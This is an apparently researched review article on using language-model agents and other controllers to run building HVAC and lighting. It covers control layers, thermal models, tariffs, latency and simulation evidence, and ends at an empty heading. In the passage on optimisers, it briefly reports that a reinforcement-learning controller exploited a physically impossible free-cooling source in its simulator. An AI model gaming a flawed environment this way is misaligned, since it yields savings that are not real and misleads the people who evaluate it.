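# Language-model agents running building heating, cooling and lighting: reliability, failure modes and human override

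## How buildings are controlled and where a language model enters the loop

A building management system (BMS), also called a building automation system, is the computer system that reads a building's sensors and controls its heating, cooling, ventilation and lighting equipment. A large language model, such as OpenAI's GPT-5, is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue a piece of writing one fragment at a time. Since 2023, researchers have been connecting language models to building management systems. Their software writes a building's measurements into a request to the model, states a goal such as keeping the rooms comfortable at the lowest energy cost, and turns the reply into commands for the equipment. A program that repeatedly acts on a model's replies in this way is called an agent.

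Most of this work concerns heating, ventilation and air conditioning (HVAC), which accounts for about 38% of the energy that buildings use worldwide, according to Neubauer, Hong and colleagues' 2026 review of 66 studies, *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems*. An agent needs a system to read from and write to, and many buildings lack one. According to NIST, the US standards institute, 60% of US commercial buildings over 4,600 square metres have a building management system (BMS), but only 13% of smaller ones do.

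### From the sensor to the operator's screen

An office floor might have one air handler, a large box that mixes outdoor air with air returning from the rooms, cools or heats the mixture over a coil of water pipes, and blows it through ducts with a fan. At each zone (a room, or a few rooms that share a thermostat), a motorised flap in the duct, called a damper, controls how much of that air enters. This is called a variable-air-volume (VAV) system. Because one air handler feeds all the zones, opening one damper takes air from the others.

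Sensors, meters, valves and dampers form the bottom layer of a building's control system. Above them are small controllers, each made for one piece of equipment. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026), a review of control architecture, describes the usual controller as a 24-volt unit with its own inputs and outputs that runs one fan-coil unit or one air handler. The controller takes building-wide values such as the outdoor temperature from the network and returns data when a higher controller polls it. The review counts five levels in the conventional scheme, from the field devices up to a central computer that handles scheduling.

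Inside the small controller runs a feedback loop, most often a proportional-integral (PI) loop. It compares a measurement with a setpoint, the target value, such as 21 °C, that the loop tries to hold. The difference is the error, and the loop computes

command = K × (error + accumulated error ÷ T)

K sets how strongly the loop reacts to an error. T, the integral time, sets how fast the response to a persistent error builds up. After T minutes of constant error, the accumulated term contributes as much as the immediate term, and it keeps adjusting the output until the error is gone. Loops like this act within seconds to minutes, and manufacturers add logic that protects the equipment, for instance by stopping a compressor from switching on and off too often.

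Supervisory control sits above the local loops. It changes their setpoints and schedules every few minutes or hours and leaves the fast adjustments to them. *Field demonstration of predictive heating control for an all-electric house* (2024) describes this division for a heat pump. The device-level loops vary compressor and fan speed to keep the room near its setpoint, usually without accounting for peak demand, changing prices or emissions. The supervisory controller adjusts the setpoint to account for them. *BESTOpt* (2026), a framework for simulating building control, has the same arrangement, with a system-level controller that sets reference values for a fan controller and a pump controller to track. An agent meant to respond to electricity prices therefore fits most naturally at the supervisory level.

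The operator works at a screen on top of these controls. *Context-aware LLM-based AI Agents for Human-centered Energy Management Systems in Smart Buildings* (He and Jazizadeh, 2025) describes the typical front end as a dashboard with alarms, graphs of past readings and setpoint controls. Designers tune it for expert users, and it offers little explanation of why the system did what it did.

Lighting control has similar layers but works on shorter timescales. An occupancy sensor, commonly an infrared detector of moving body heat, switches the lights on when somebody enters and off after a set time without movement. If that time is too short, the lights go off while someone is sitting still and reading. For daylight dimming, a light sensor measures the room's brightness and a controller dims the lamps until daylight and lamplight together meet a target, often around 500 lux on an office desk.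 Schedules control the rest, such as lighting in corridors and during cleaning hours.

People notice a change in light immediately, so local controls have to handle switching and dimming. Heating can run before the energy price rises because walls and furniture hold warmth, but an office can't be lit in advance. That leaves a supervisory agent to set the schedules, target levels and switch-off delays. Lamps also warm the room, so dimming them in summer saves a little cooling.

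### What counts as a comfortable, ventilated room

A controller that only minimised cost would switch everything off, so every study also needs a measure of occupant comfort. The simplest is a temperature band. In *Evaluating Rollout-Verified Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of a Reasoning Model*, Shioda, Terashima and Nagai (2026) had GPT-5 run the air conditioning of a simulated Tokyo office in summer and used a band of 25 to 27 °C around a setpoint of 26 °C. Any thermostat can check whether the air is within a band, but comfort also depends on things like sun on a window seat or having to wear a suit.

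The predicted mean vote (PMV) combines air temperature, the temperature of surrounding surfaces, air speed, humidity, clothing and physical activity into a score from −3 (cold) to +3 (hot) that estimates the average vote of a large group of people. Values from −0.5 to +0.5 usually count as comfortable, and the accompanying formula predicts that about 10% of people will be dissatisfied at either edge of that range and 5% even at zero. Most buildings measure only temperature and perhaps humidity, so someone has to assume the other inputs. A PMV from a simulation therefore depends partly on the researchers' assumptions about factors such as clothing.

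Carbon dioxide is the usual indicator of ventilation. People breathe it out at a fairly steady rate, so a high concentration in an occupied room means that little outdoor air is reaching each person. Outdoor air holds roughly 420 parts per million (ppm), and Shioda and colleagues set a limit of 1,000 ppm, in line with Japan's hygiene standard for buildings. Carbon dioxide readings do not measure fumes from carpets or printers, which build up even in an empty room. Concentrations also vary between zones, so one ventilation command for a whole floor can oversupply most rooms while the most crowded one exceeds the limit, and an average across the rooms hides this.

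How a study measures violations matters as much as the limit itself. Shioda and colleagues report three measures. Compliance is the share of occupied minutes, across all zones, that stay within the limit. Integrated deviation multiplies the size of each excess by its duration, so one zone 1 °C outside the band for an hour adds 1 °C·h. The peak is the value at the worst moment. Two rooms can have the same integrated deviation but very different compliance. With a limit of 1,000 ppm, a room at 1,010 ppm for a ten-hour day and a room at 1,200 ppm for half an hour of that day both accumulate 100 ppm·h, but compliance is 0% in the first and 95% in the second.

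### Fixed rules, optimisers and learned controllers

Nearly all buildings run on fixed schedules and if-then sequences that an engineer wrote in advance, such as heating to 21 °C from seven in the morning, letting the temperature fall to 16 °C at night, and starting the second chiller when the first reaches full load. ASHRAE, the professional society of heating and cooling engineers, publishes a standard set of sequences as Guideline 36 because, according to *Guideline 36-2021* (2021), sequences written separately for each building tend to be simplified and so use more energy. A paper from ACEEE, an American energy-efficiency organisation, lists the features the guideline standardises, including modes for warm-up, occupied hours and night; resets of supply-air temperature and duct pressure; ventilation that follows carbon dioxide sensors; and automatic fault detection.

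One of these sequences, trim and respond, uses simple rules to keep duct pressure low without solving an optimisation problem. In the version that Shioda and colleagues adapted for their baseline (the controller against which they measured savings), any zone damper more than 95% open sends a request for more duct pressure. Every two minutes, the rule lowers the pressure setpoint by 12 pascals if there is room to trim, or raises it by 12 pascals per request, keeping it between 250 and 600 pascals. The fan settles near the lowest pressure that still serves the zone with the highest demand. However, the coordination logic is fixed at design time. It includes no weather forecast, and no price unless an engineer wrote one in.

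Model predictive control (MPC) replaces the rules with a calculation. The controller holds a model of the building,

x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k), d(k))

where x is the building's state (temperatures, mainly), u the commands and d the things nobody controls, such as weather and occupancy. It searches for the sequence of commands that gives the lowest total cost over the coming hours while the predicted temperatures stay within limits. Then it applies only the first command, takes new measurements and solves the whole problem again. The repetition is there because the model is never fully accurate and its errors compound quickly from step to step, as *Machine Learning for Smart and Energy-Efficient Buildings* (2022) explains. *MPC-Based Hierarchical Control of a Multi-Zone Commercial HVAC System* (2021) gives typical figures: a model that steps forward five minutes at a time, a plan covering 24 hours,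 and a new decision every 15 minutes. That decision covers only the outdoor-air flow and the temperature of the air leaving the air handler. A feedback controller underneath sets the air flow and supply temperature for each zone.

With reinforcement learning (RL), the work of finding good commands happens before the controller runs the building. A program tries commands, usually in simulation, receives a numerical reward after each, and adjusts itself until it has a policy, a direct mapping from readings to commands. Shioda and colleagues rewarded their RL controller for temperatures near 26 °C and penalised it for leaving the comfort band, for high carbon dioxide and for electrical power use. It trained over 10,000 simulated operating days, or about 27 years, which is too long to do in an occupied building. People also choose the weights in the reward, and if those weights encode a bad trade-off,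 training will reinforce it.

Both methods can beat good fixed rules in tests, but neither is widely used in ordinary buildings. A model or policy made for one building does not transfer easily to the next, few people have the skills to make one, and a trained neural network gives an operator little basis for judging its commands. Neubauer and colleagues add that connecting old, badly documented buildings often costs more than it would save. These problems are the reason for trying a language model, which has general knowledge of dampers and coils from its training, accepts a description of the building in plain words, and can return a readable reason along with a number. Shioda and colleagues make this case, but they also caution that a language model is not a physical simulator and that nothing in its training guarantees it will correctly predict what a command will do in a particular building.

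### One cycle of a language-model loop

Shioda and colleagues publish the full prompt they send to the model, so their control loop is a good example to follow. The building is an emulator, a program that computes the physics of four office zones minute by minute. Every five minutes from 8:00 to 18:00, ordinary software starts the cycle by collecting the temperature and carbon dioxide level in each zone, how much each changed in the last minute, the outdoor temperature and its trend, the time, and the previous commands. It writes these as JSON, a plain-text format of named fields and values.

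Electricity prices can enter the same way. That office had none, but He and Jazizadeh built a household agent with simulated appliances and wrote a time-of-use tariff, in which the price varies by hour, into the model's standing instructions. The tariff had a peak rate from 17:00 to 20:00, an off-peak rate for the other hours, credits for solar power sold to the grid and a night discount for charging cars.

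The software then sends the readings together with two fixed pieces of text. The first describes the task. It gives the comfort band and the carbon dioxide limit, and explains that fan and pump power rises with the cube of speed and that at least one damper should stay fully open so that the fan does not push against closed flaps. The second specifies the reply format, a single JSON object with one field for step-by-step reasoning and another for the commands. The commands are seven numbers that set the four zone dampers, the outdoor-air damper, the chilled-water valve and the fan speed.

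The model has only this text to work from. The text omits duct pressures, wall temperatures and the state of the cooling coil, so two different physical situations can produce the same request.

At 09:20 on one simulated July morning, zone 4 was the warmest at about 26.5 °C, and zone 1 was close to its carbon dioxide limit. GPT-5 opened zone 4's damper to 0.90 of full travel and trimmed the dampers of zones 2 and 3. It also raised the outdoor-air damper from 0.40 to 0.42 and the valve from 0.51 to 0.53, and left the fan setting unchanged. In its reasoning field, it forecast that zone 4 would cool by 0.1 to 0.2 °C.

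Ordinary software processes the model's output before any command reaches the equipment. A parser checks that all seven fields are present and numeric, and a bounds check then clips each value to its permitted range, for example 0.05 to 0.60 for the outdoor-air damper. This is the simplest kind of guard layer, which is software outside the model that checks, limits or rejects its commands. The software logs the reasoning text but does not act on it.

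A smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, generated 12,800 replies while the researchers were trying to improve it, and 614 (4.8%) were unusable. More than half of those hit the length limit before finishing, and most of the rest were broken JSON. None of the usable replies needed clipping. So the parsing and clipping code mostly caught unfinished or malformed text, and it would not have stopped a bad command that was correctly formatted and within range. The researchers state that clipping guarantees neither comfort nor ventilation.

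In the emulator, the checked numbers go directly into the physics simulation. In a real building, the software would write them to the BMS, which ranks competing commands by priority. The commands stay constant for five minutes, and the next set of readings shows their effect. At 09:25 zone 1 was at 25.82 °C and 991 ppm, much as forecast, while zone 4 was at 26.47 °C and had cooled less than GPT-5 had predicted. Those figures went into the next request. In this closed-loop control, each command depends on measurements that reflect earlier commands, and no person approves the individual steps. GPT-5's weights stayed frozen throughout, so the prediction error did not change the model. Correction came only through the new readings, as it does in a PI loop.

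Other designs let the model fetch data itself. In He and Jazizadeh's prototype, the model calls separate functions to list the devices, return their current state and execute a command. Fetching the list first is meant to stop the model from commanding a device that the house does not have.

### Adviser, setpoint chooser, direct commander

When the model works as an adviser, its output goes to a person or another controller instead of directly to the equipment. Neubauer and colleagues describe a system by Liang and co-workers in which a language model proposes adjustments to the tuning of an MPC controller, and the MPC still enforces the limits. Each call costs one to three US cents. The usual adviser is more like a chat window in which an operator or a resident asks questions. The danger is that somebody acts on a fluent but wrong answer. He and Jazizadeh tested their agent with 120 requests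 across data from four real homes, and it was right on 86% of device-control requests but on only 49% of questions that required a cost estimate. The cost result matters more here because an agent under a time-of-use tariff has to get costs right.

A language model used as a setpoint chooser sets target temperatures and leaves the rest to the local control loops. Sawada, Mizuno and colleagues (2025), in *Office-in-the-Loop*, used a model this way in a working office in Japan, giving it sensor data, occupancy and the occupants' reports of how warm they felt. A bad setpoint makes people uncomfortable, but the equipment's protective logic keeps working. A range limit on one temperature is also easy to write and easy for an operator to understand.

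A direct commander sets the dampers, valves and fan speeds itself, as GPT-5 did in the Tokyo emulator. It can save energy that a setpoint chooser cannot, for example by using colder supply air and less fan power for the same cooling, but the zone loops no longer trim each room's temperature between decisions. The prompt in that study describes the model as a supervisory agent and includes a request for "actuator setpoints", but the model returns damper positions, so a system's outputs are a better guide to its role than its makers' description.

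Systems that control the same thing can differ in whether a human must approve their commands. Neubauer and colleagues sort systems by responsibility into four levels. At the first, the model advises and a human decides. At the second, the model produces something, such as code or a set of parameters, that a human reviews. At the third, the model acts alone where the stakes are low, as with comfort setpoints. At the fourth, it acts alone where safety is involved, as with equipment sequencing or emergency ventilation. They found no study at the fourth level. A model that chooses setpoints could be at the first or third level, depending on whether a person must approve its choices.

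The review argues that language models belong mainly in advisory roles, where the difficulty lies in reading manuals, point names and operators' requests, and that established numerical methods are better suited to well-posed control problems. It bases this judgement on current evidence and accepts that it could change.

### Response time and loop speed

Language models respond slowly compared with control equipment. Over the simulated week, GPT-5 took 45 seconds on average to return a command, 66 seconds at the 95th percentile and 94 seconds at worst, including network delays. A new command was due every 300 seconds, so even the slowest reply used less than a third of the interval.

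The delay has to be short compared with the time it takes the controlled quantity to go wrong. The temperature of an occupied office drifts over many minutes, so a command based on readings 45 seconds old is still sensible. Duct pressure changes within seconds of a damper moving, so a model that needs 45 seconds to adjust a fan would always be responding to outdated readings. According to Neubauer and colleagues, HVAC control loops range from seconds for fast VAV dampers to several minutes for chiller sequencing, which determines which cooling machines run. They cite one language-model system for a hospital's chillers that needs about two seconds per step in a simulation calibrated to the plant, no slower than comparable model-based control.

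In its summary of barriers, the same review goes further and calls direct closed-loop control by language models infeasible because of latency. That is too sweeping, since the five-minute loop in Tokyo commanded dampers directly and all its replies came in time. But the emulator made this easier. It calculated air flows in one-minute steps, which leaves out changes in a duct that take only seconds, and as the paper describes the loop, simulated time advanced only after a command had arrived. In a real building, the rooms would keep warming while the model computed. A model commanding dampers directly there would probably need a conventional loop underneath to hold duct pressure, which would make its role close to choosing setpoints.

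Running the model on site removes the network delay, but the model still needs time to compute each reply. On a data-centre graphics processor, gpt-oss-20b produced about 45 tokens (words or parts of words) per second. At that speed, a reply of 4,000 tokens, the maximum in the training runs, would take about a minute and a half. Longer reasoning may well give better commands, but it takes proportionally more time, so the designer has to decide how much reasoning to allow between two readings and what the equipment does when a reply is late.

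## Thermal inertia, tariffs and fresh air: what a cost-minimising controller has to calculate

How much harm a late or mistaken command does depends on how fast the room warms. That in turn depends on how easily heat gets in and how much of it the building can soak up. The same two quantities decide whether a controller can buy cooling before the price of electricity rises. The simplest equation that contains both treats a room as one lump of material at one temperature:

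C dT/dt = (T_out − T)/R + gains − cooling

T is the indoor temperature, T_out the outdoor temperature and t the time in hours. C is the heat capacity, the kilowatt-hours it takes to warm the room by one degree. R is the thermal resistance, the temperature difference that drives one kilowatt of heat through the walls, windows and gaps. Gains are the heat from people, lamps, computers and sunshine, and cooling is the rate at which the air conditioning removes heat, both in kilowatts.

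Take a room with R = 5 K/kW and C = 4 kWh/K (a kelvin, K, is the same size as a degree Celsius). It is 35 °C outside, the gains are 2 kW, and the room starts at 22 °C. If the cooling stops, 2.6 kW leaks in from outside and joins the 2 kW of gains, so the temperature starts to climb at 1.15 °C an hour. The climb slows as the room gets closer to the outdoor temperature, and it would end at 35 + 5 × 2 = 45 °C. In between, the temperature follows

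T(t) = 45 − 23 e^(−t/20)

The 20 in the exponent is R × C, the thermal time constant in hours. The room reaches 26 °C after about 3.8 hours and 26.2 °C after four. So a controller that cools this room to 22 °C just before a four-hour price peak can switch the cooling off for nearly the whole peak and keep the room below 26 °C.

Suppose C is really 2 kWh/K, because the office has thin partitions and a carpet over its concrete floor. The time constant drops to 10 hours. The room passes 26 °C after 1.9 hours and reaches about 29.6 °C by the end of the peak.

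### Air warms faster than walls

A thermostat measures the air, but most of a building's stored heat sits in its walls, floors and furniture, whose temperature lags behind the air's. *Scalable Supervisory HVAC Control for Linear Objectives* (Dierking, Khabbazi et al., 2026) therefore simulates a house in Indiana as two heat capacities joined by a resistance. The fitted values are 7.08 kWh/K for the air and the surfaces close to it, 17.54 kWh/K for the deeper fabric, and 0.504 K/kW for the resistance between them. On a week held out from the fitting, the model's typical error was 0.43 °C when its starting temperature was reset to the measured one every 24 hours.

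With those values, the house has two time constants, about 2.3 hours and about 60 hours. A short burst of cooling chills the air while the walls stay warm, so the air then rebounds much faster than the one-lump equation predicts with its single time constant. Longer cooling cools the walls too. Two lumps seem to be enough for most purposes. *Identifying Grey-box Thermal Models with Bayesian Neural Networks* (2020) cites earlier work in which a model with two capacities was only negligibly less accurate than one with twenty.

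It is harder to get the values right for a particular building. An earlier winter fit of the same house, in *Field demonstration of predictive heating control for an all-electric house*, gave nearly the same resistance to the outdoors (2.04 K/kW against 2.15) but twice the resistance between air and fabric (1.06 K/kW against 0.504). Across many homes, *Unmasking the Role of Remote Sensors in Comfort, Energy and Demand Response* (2024) found time constants of 1 to 27 hours in the cooling season and 1 to 157 hours in the heating season. Rooms in the same house often differed by several hours. A time constant should depend only on the building, so such a large seasonal difference suggests that the fits also include effects nobody measured, such as sunshine or an open window. Errors of that kind could easily halve the estimate of C.

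### Pricing the strategy

SMUD, Sacramento's municipal electricity utility, lists its 2026 rates in its *Commercial Rate Guide*. A business with a demand of 21 to 299 kW pays 23.41 cents per kilowatt-hour on summer weekdays from 16:00 to 21:00 and 12.15 cents at other times. The example below shortens the peak to four hours, holds the outdoor temperature at 35 °C throughout, and assumes that each kilowatt of electricity removes four kilowatts of heat, as the chiller does in the Tokyo simulation by Shioda and colleagues.

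The plain strategy holds the room at 26 °C, the warmest temperature allowed. That takes 3.8 kW of cooling, which uses 0.95 kW of electricity. Over the four hours before the peak and the four peak hours, it uses 7.6 kWh and costs $1.35.

The alternative cools the room steadily from 26 °C to 22 °C in the four hours before the peak, then switches the cooling off. It uses about 8.4 kWh, including the little needed to bring the room back down from 26.2 °C afterwards, and costs $1.02. Pre-cooling uses 10% more electricity, because a colder room lets in more heat, but costs 25% less. If C is half the assumed value and the controller restarts the cooling when the room reaches 26 °C, the saving shrinks from 33 cents a day to about 13.

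How early should the cooling start, and how large must the price difference be? Dierking and colleagues derive a neat answer from the one-lump equation. Over one time step Δt, a room keeps a fraction a = e^(−Δt/RC) of any extra cold stored in it. Cooling harder now pays if

a × next price > current price

With hourly steps and a 20-hour time constant, a is 0.95, so a price rise of a little over 5% is enough to justify pre-cooling. With a 10-hour time constant, it takes about 11%. SMUD's price nearly doubles, so pre-cooling is worthwhile in both cases. This explains why Dierking and colleagues found that their controller's savings hardly changed with the time constant they assumed. The controller measured the temperature again at every step. Over a simulated summer week, it captured 86.6% of the saving available to a controller with perfect knowledge of the house, the weather and the prices.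 The perfect-knowledge controller saved the rest mostly by pre-cooling for longer, which also cooled the deep fabric. Results were more sensitive to the assumed limit on how fast the room could change temperature, which determines how early cooling has to begin.

That is encouraging for a language model with only approximate information about the building, as long as its price data are right. A faulty price feed that put the peak in the wrong hours would reverse the decision.

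### A charge for the highest moment

Many commercial tariffs also include a demand charge, which depends on the highest power a customer draws. SMUD has two for this class of customer. In summer months, it charges $9.96 per kilowatt of demand in the peak period. Every month, it also charges $6.454 per kilowatt of the customer's highest demand at any time in the previous twelve months.

Pre-cooling lowers the first and can raise the second. Near the end of the four-hour pull-down, the example room needs 8.6 kW of cooling, which takes 2.15 kW of electricity, compared with 0.95 kW to hold 26 °C. Suppose a building pre-cools many such rooms at once and its other loads are level, so that its total demand peaks when cooling does. The year's bill per room then changes roughly as follows.

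| | Pre-cooling over 4 hours | Pre-cooling over 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Energy, 85 summer weekdays | −$28 | −$24 |
| Summer peak demand, 4 months | −$38 | −$38 |
| Highest demand of the year, 12 months | +$93 | +$54 |
| Total | +$27 | −$8 |

A controller that considered only the two energy rates would choose the four-hour version and report a saving every day, but the annual bill would rise. Spreading the pre-cooling over eight hours gives a small annual saving instead, and staggering the rooms would save more. The calculation overstates the benefit of pre-cooling for most places, because few have 85 weekdays at 35 °C.

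A demand charge also makes brief mistakes expensive. Under the City of Palo Alto Utilities' *Large Non-Residential Electric Time of Use Service* (2026), a tariff for customers of 1,000 kW and more, the utility bases the demand charge on the month's highest 15-minute interval. An extra kilowatt for 15 minutes at the summer peak costs 5 cents in energy, but it adds $47.54 in demand charges if that interval sets the month's maximum. After that, use up to the same level adds no further demand charge that month, so the best plan changes. An agent can only take this into account if its software includes the month's highest demand so far in the request.

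Learned controllers have struggled with demand charges. Zhao, Gammulle and Fernando (2026), in *When does deep reinforcement learning pay off in HVAC supervisory control?*, simulated a Brisbane office with a 400 m³ tank of chilled water and a demand charge of 20 Australian dollars per kilowatt. Their reinforcement-learning agent cut the week's cost by 7.8%, compared with 6.3% for a tuned rule and 17.4% for a schedule with perfect foresight. The agent learned by itself to use the cheap midday hours, but its peak demand was 275 kW, compared with 279 kW for the same plant without storage and 209 kW for the tuned rule. The charge depends on the single hour of highest demand in the week, and in 100,000 training steps the agent did not learn how its earlier actions affected that hour. A second training run saved only 4.0%, less than the rule.

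Zhao and colleagues also tested pre-cooling in a 100 m² office zone, with a peak price six times the midday price. A hand-written rule that held 22 °C at midday and 25 °C during the peak saved 12.0% compared with a constant 24 °C. The RL agent learned the same strategy but applied it less strongly and saved 5.6%. Any agent meant to save money by shifting cooling should be compared with a rule like this, because an engineer can write one in a few minutes.

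### Why the limits decide the behaviour

The cheapest plan of all, switching everything off, would leave the example room at 31 °C by the end of a ten-hour day. With constraints to rule that out, the task becomes

minimise the sum of price × power × Δt, plus the demand charges

subject to: temperature within its band in every occupied zone; carbon dioxide below its limit; every command within what the equipment can do

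Shioda and colleagues' version minimises electricity use alone, and they comment that a saving is not useful if the controller achieves it by cutting cooling or outdoor air until people are uncomfortable.

The constraints also affect how much a controller saves. With a flat price, the cheapest permitted plan in summer is to keep the room at the upper temperature limit whenever it is occupied. Raising the example room's limit from 26 to 27 °C cuts its cooling from 3.8 to 3.6 kW, about 5%, with no improvement in the controller. When two controllers work to different limits, part of the difference in their savings comes from the limits. A good optimiser also operates right at a limit, so small errors push it over. For that reason, Shioda and colleagues gave their rule-based baseline a carbon dioxide setpoint of 950 ppm under a limit of 1,000 ppm.

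Small comfort violations can make a controller look better than it is. Under a flat tariff, the simple controllers that Dierking and colleagues tested saved $1.15 over the week, while the "omniscient" optimal controller saved $1.00. No controller can save more than a true optimum under the same constraints, but the simple controllers let the house run slightly warm when people came home, by a total of 0.16 °C·h, and the optimal one did not. The violation is trivial for comfort, but ranking the controllers by savings alone would put them in the wrong order.

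A designer can also write a limit as a penalty, which lets the controller exceed it when the savings are large enough. The reward that Shioda and colleagues used for their RL controller deducts 0.2 points a minute for each kilowatt of electrical power. The carbon dioxide penalty is 0.5 points greater well above 1,000 ppm than well below it, so the controller scores higher by exceeding that level if doing so saves more than 2.5 kW. Above 1,100 ppm a further penalty of 10 points applies, equivalent to 50 kW, which is far more than the whole system draws on average. The controller can therefore gain by exceeding the first threshold but, in practice, not the second. A prompt that asks a language model to keep people comfortable and save money implies the same kind of exchange rate, but nobody has written it down, and it may change from one reply to the next.

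Optimisers also exploit errors in the model they train on. Zhao and colleagues report that whenever their simulation contained a physically impossible source of free cooling, the RL agent quickly found it. They caught these errors by reporting how much of the required cooling each controller failed to deliver.

### Fresh air

Carbon dioxide follows an equation of the same form as heat. If V is the room's volume, Q the flow of outdoor air, G the rate at which people exhale carbon dioxide and c its concentration, then

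V dc/dt = G + Q (c_out − c)

and the concentration settles at c_out + G/Q. Ten people who each exhale 18 litres of carbon dioxide an hour produce 0.18 m³ an hour between them. With 300 m³/h of outdoor air at 420 ppm, they raise the concentration by 600 ppm, to about 1,020. With 200 m³/h the rise is 900 ppm and the room settles at about 1,320. Keeping it at 1,000 takes about 310 m³/h.

Hot outdoor air costs money to cool. A flow of 300 m³/h carries about 0.1 kW of heat for every degree between outdoors and indoors. The example room, at R = 5 K/kW, takes in a total of 0.2 kW per degree, so if ten people worked there, fresh air would account for half of that heat gain. Cutting the flow to 200 m³/h would remove about 0.3 kW of cooling load at 26 °C. That saves less than 2 cents an hour at SMUD's peak price, plus the avoided cost of drying the extra air. Shutting the outdoor-air damper would remove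 about a quarter of the room's cooling load. A controller with a temperature limit but no ventilation limit would cut costs by doing that, and the thermostat would not detect the lack of fresh air.

Ventilation can also be shifted in time, though less than heating can. In a room of 270 m³ with 200 m³/h of outdoor air, the time constant V/Q is 1.35 hours. If the air is fresh when ten people walk in, the CO₂ concentration takes about 84 minutes to pass 1,000 ppm. A controller could flush the room before the price rises and reduce the flow for about the first hour of the peak. This requires information on how many people are coming and when.

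### Light

Lighting savings are the simplest to calculate because dimming has an immediate effect on the bill. Dimming the example room's lamps by 200 W for the four peak hours saves 0.8 kWh, or 19 cents, which is more than half of what pre-cooling saved. The controller needs no forecast or model of the walls. Dimming also lowers peak demand, which saves about $2 a month per room in summer.

The heat from the lamps arrives more slowly. If dimming cuts this heat by 200 W, the room with its cooling off reaches 25.99 °C after four hours instead of 26.17 °C, which in this case keeps it inside the limit. When the cooling is running, the same dimming saves another 50 W at the chiller. In winter, the heating has to replace the lost heat. The controller needs a minimum light level as well as a temperature band, so that the desks stay bright enough to work at.

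### Can a language model do these calculations?

An agent can attempt the calculation in its reasoning text, call a program that does it, or use a thermal model that a person or another language model built beforehand. Evidence on the first approach is mixed, and results depend on the model. In *Verifier-Based Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Reasoning Models for Thermal Energy Storage Control*, Shioda, Terashima and Nagai (2026) asked language models to schedule a heat pump and a thermal store hour by hour for a simulated office, to minimise carbon emissions. The calculation is the same as above, with carbon intensity in place of price. GPT-5 came close to the exact optimum of 60.8 kg of carbon dioxide without any training on the task. A smaller open model produced 70.5 kg, which fell to 61.2 kg after training on 30 example prompts. GPT-4o, which answers without an extended reasoning phase,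 produced higher emissions than a building with no thermal store.

That problem was deliberately easy, since simple addition gives the contents of a store. A room is harder to predict because it leaks and its walls hold heat that the agent can't observe. Smaller language models make measurable errors in predicting temperature and carbon dioxide even five minutes ahead. *Evaluating LLMs as Interpretable Controllers for Dynamical Systems* (2026) had five language models control a thermal environment with a heater and a fan, and the smaller ones often misjudged what the heater and fan would do. Access to a physics-based prediction tool made control smoother and saved energy, which supports leaving the calculations to ordinary software.

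This requires a thermal model of each building. Walczak and Bergés (2026), in *Exploring LLM-Powered Agents for Modeling Thermal Dynamics of Buildings*, automated this work at Amazon with a system called ThermalForge. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, writes a thermal model as code, and an ordinary optimiser fits its parameters to thermostat data. The language model then reviews the errors, comments on what worked and writes a new version. After ten rounds, the system keeps the best physics model and uses five more rounds to develop a neural network that corrects the remaining errors.

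They ran it on 300 US homes with a year of thermostat records, using only days with heating. They used 80% of each home's days for fitting, 10% for choosing between models and 10% for the final test, in which the model predicted the next 24 hourly temperatures. Their main measure is the error that 90% of predictions stay below. It was 1.47 °F (0.8 °C) with the neural correction and 3.04 °F (1.7 °C) for a single run of the physics stage alone. They compared the system with an established automatic method that starts from the one-lump equation and adds parts only while each one improves the fit significantly. They conclude that the language-model system performs as well as or better than automated methods of this kind, and allows more freedom in the form of the model.

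Much of the configuration had little effect on accuracy. Adding expert guidance on thermal modelling to the prompt changed the physics-only error from 3.04 to 3.23 °F, a slight increase that the researchers do not consider significant. Limiting the choice of neural network left the error between 1.47 and 1.75 °F.

By chance, the results of five runs on the same home with the same prompt could differ by several degrees Fahrenheit. Keeping the run that did best on validation data removed much of that spread. Single runs got worse when the language model decided when to stop improving the physics model, because it stopped too early, but the best of five such runs did about as well as the best of five full runs. Walczak and Bergés report that the five early-stopping runs used 14% as many tokens in the physics stage as five full runs, which is about 70% as many as one full run.

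An error of 0.8 °C over a day is small enough to be useful for planning inside a 4 °C range, at least in heating weather. The study included no summer days, so it did not test the case in which pre-cooling matters. Its inputs were indoor and outdoor temperature and heating run time, without sunshine or occupancy, and nobody used the resulting models to control a house. Thermostat records mostly show homes near their usual setpoints, so they may not cover the conditions created by a plan that cools a building by four degrees and then shuts off the plant. The neural correction accounted for most of the accuracy, and Walczak and Bergés note that purely data-driven models are weak outside the data they learned from. The generated physics models did not always keep to the standard resistance-and-capacity form either, so the researchers could not compare fitted values across runs, and an operator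 might not be able to tell from them whether C was 4 or 2.

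## Simulated offices: language models choosing temperature setpoints

Most evidence on language models as building controllers comes from simulation. Neubauer and colleagues reviewed 66 peer-reviewed studies published between 2023 and March 2026. Of the 15 that concern control, 12 tested the controller only in a simulated building. The largest group, 32 studies, uses language models to write or update energy models of buildings. This is much easier to evaluate, because a generated energy model either runs or fails, and an engineer can correct it before anyone relies on it. A controller has to be tested on a building that responds to its commands. Old sensor records don't help much, because they show how the rooms responded to other commands.

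The review grades each study by how realistic its evidence is. Simulation-only studies use a synthetic building or synthetic data. Retrospective field data are records from a working building, analysed afterwards. A lab study uses a test rig or recruited participants. A pilot is a short deployment in a real building with measured results, and an operational deployment is sustained or repeated routine use. The group of studies on control contains 12 simulations, one study of retrospective data and two pilots. Both pilots report the same trial, in which Sawada and colleagues let a model choose setpoints in a Japanese office. None of the review's 66 studies reached operational deployment.

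The review also grades each study's readiness for adoption. It reserves "ready-now" for workflows that operators have used in sustained or repeated operation under human oversight. No study qualified, since there were no operational deployments. Three were "near-term", including the two office pilots, and the other 63 were "research-only".

One person did all the grading, without a second rater. The search covered only one index of peer-reviewed work, so it left out preprints, vendors' reports and most failed deployments. The studies most often used GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and newer models may well do better. That alone would not change the grades, because they are based on where a controller has been tried.

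### How the simulated buildings work

Like the emulator of the Tokyo office, a simulator calculates how the rooms respond to each command and returns new readings. Researchers can test different controllers on the same days and weather, which is impossible in a real office.

The two relevant simulators are EnergyPlus and BEAR. EnergyPlus, which is widely used, calculates temperatures and equipment behaviour from a detailed description of a building and a weather file. The Sinergym software lets a program control an EnergyPlus building step by step. BEAR describes a building using only the temperature of each room, the outdoor temperature, sunshine, ground temperature and the heat given off by occupants. The controller sends BEAR one number per room, from −1 for full cooling to +1 for full heating. That number is a valve opening, so a model working in BEAR controls the equipment directly instead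 of choosing a setpoint.

### GPT-4 against a trained controller

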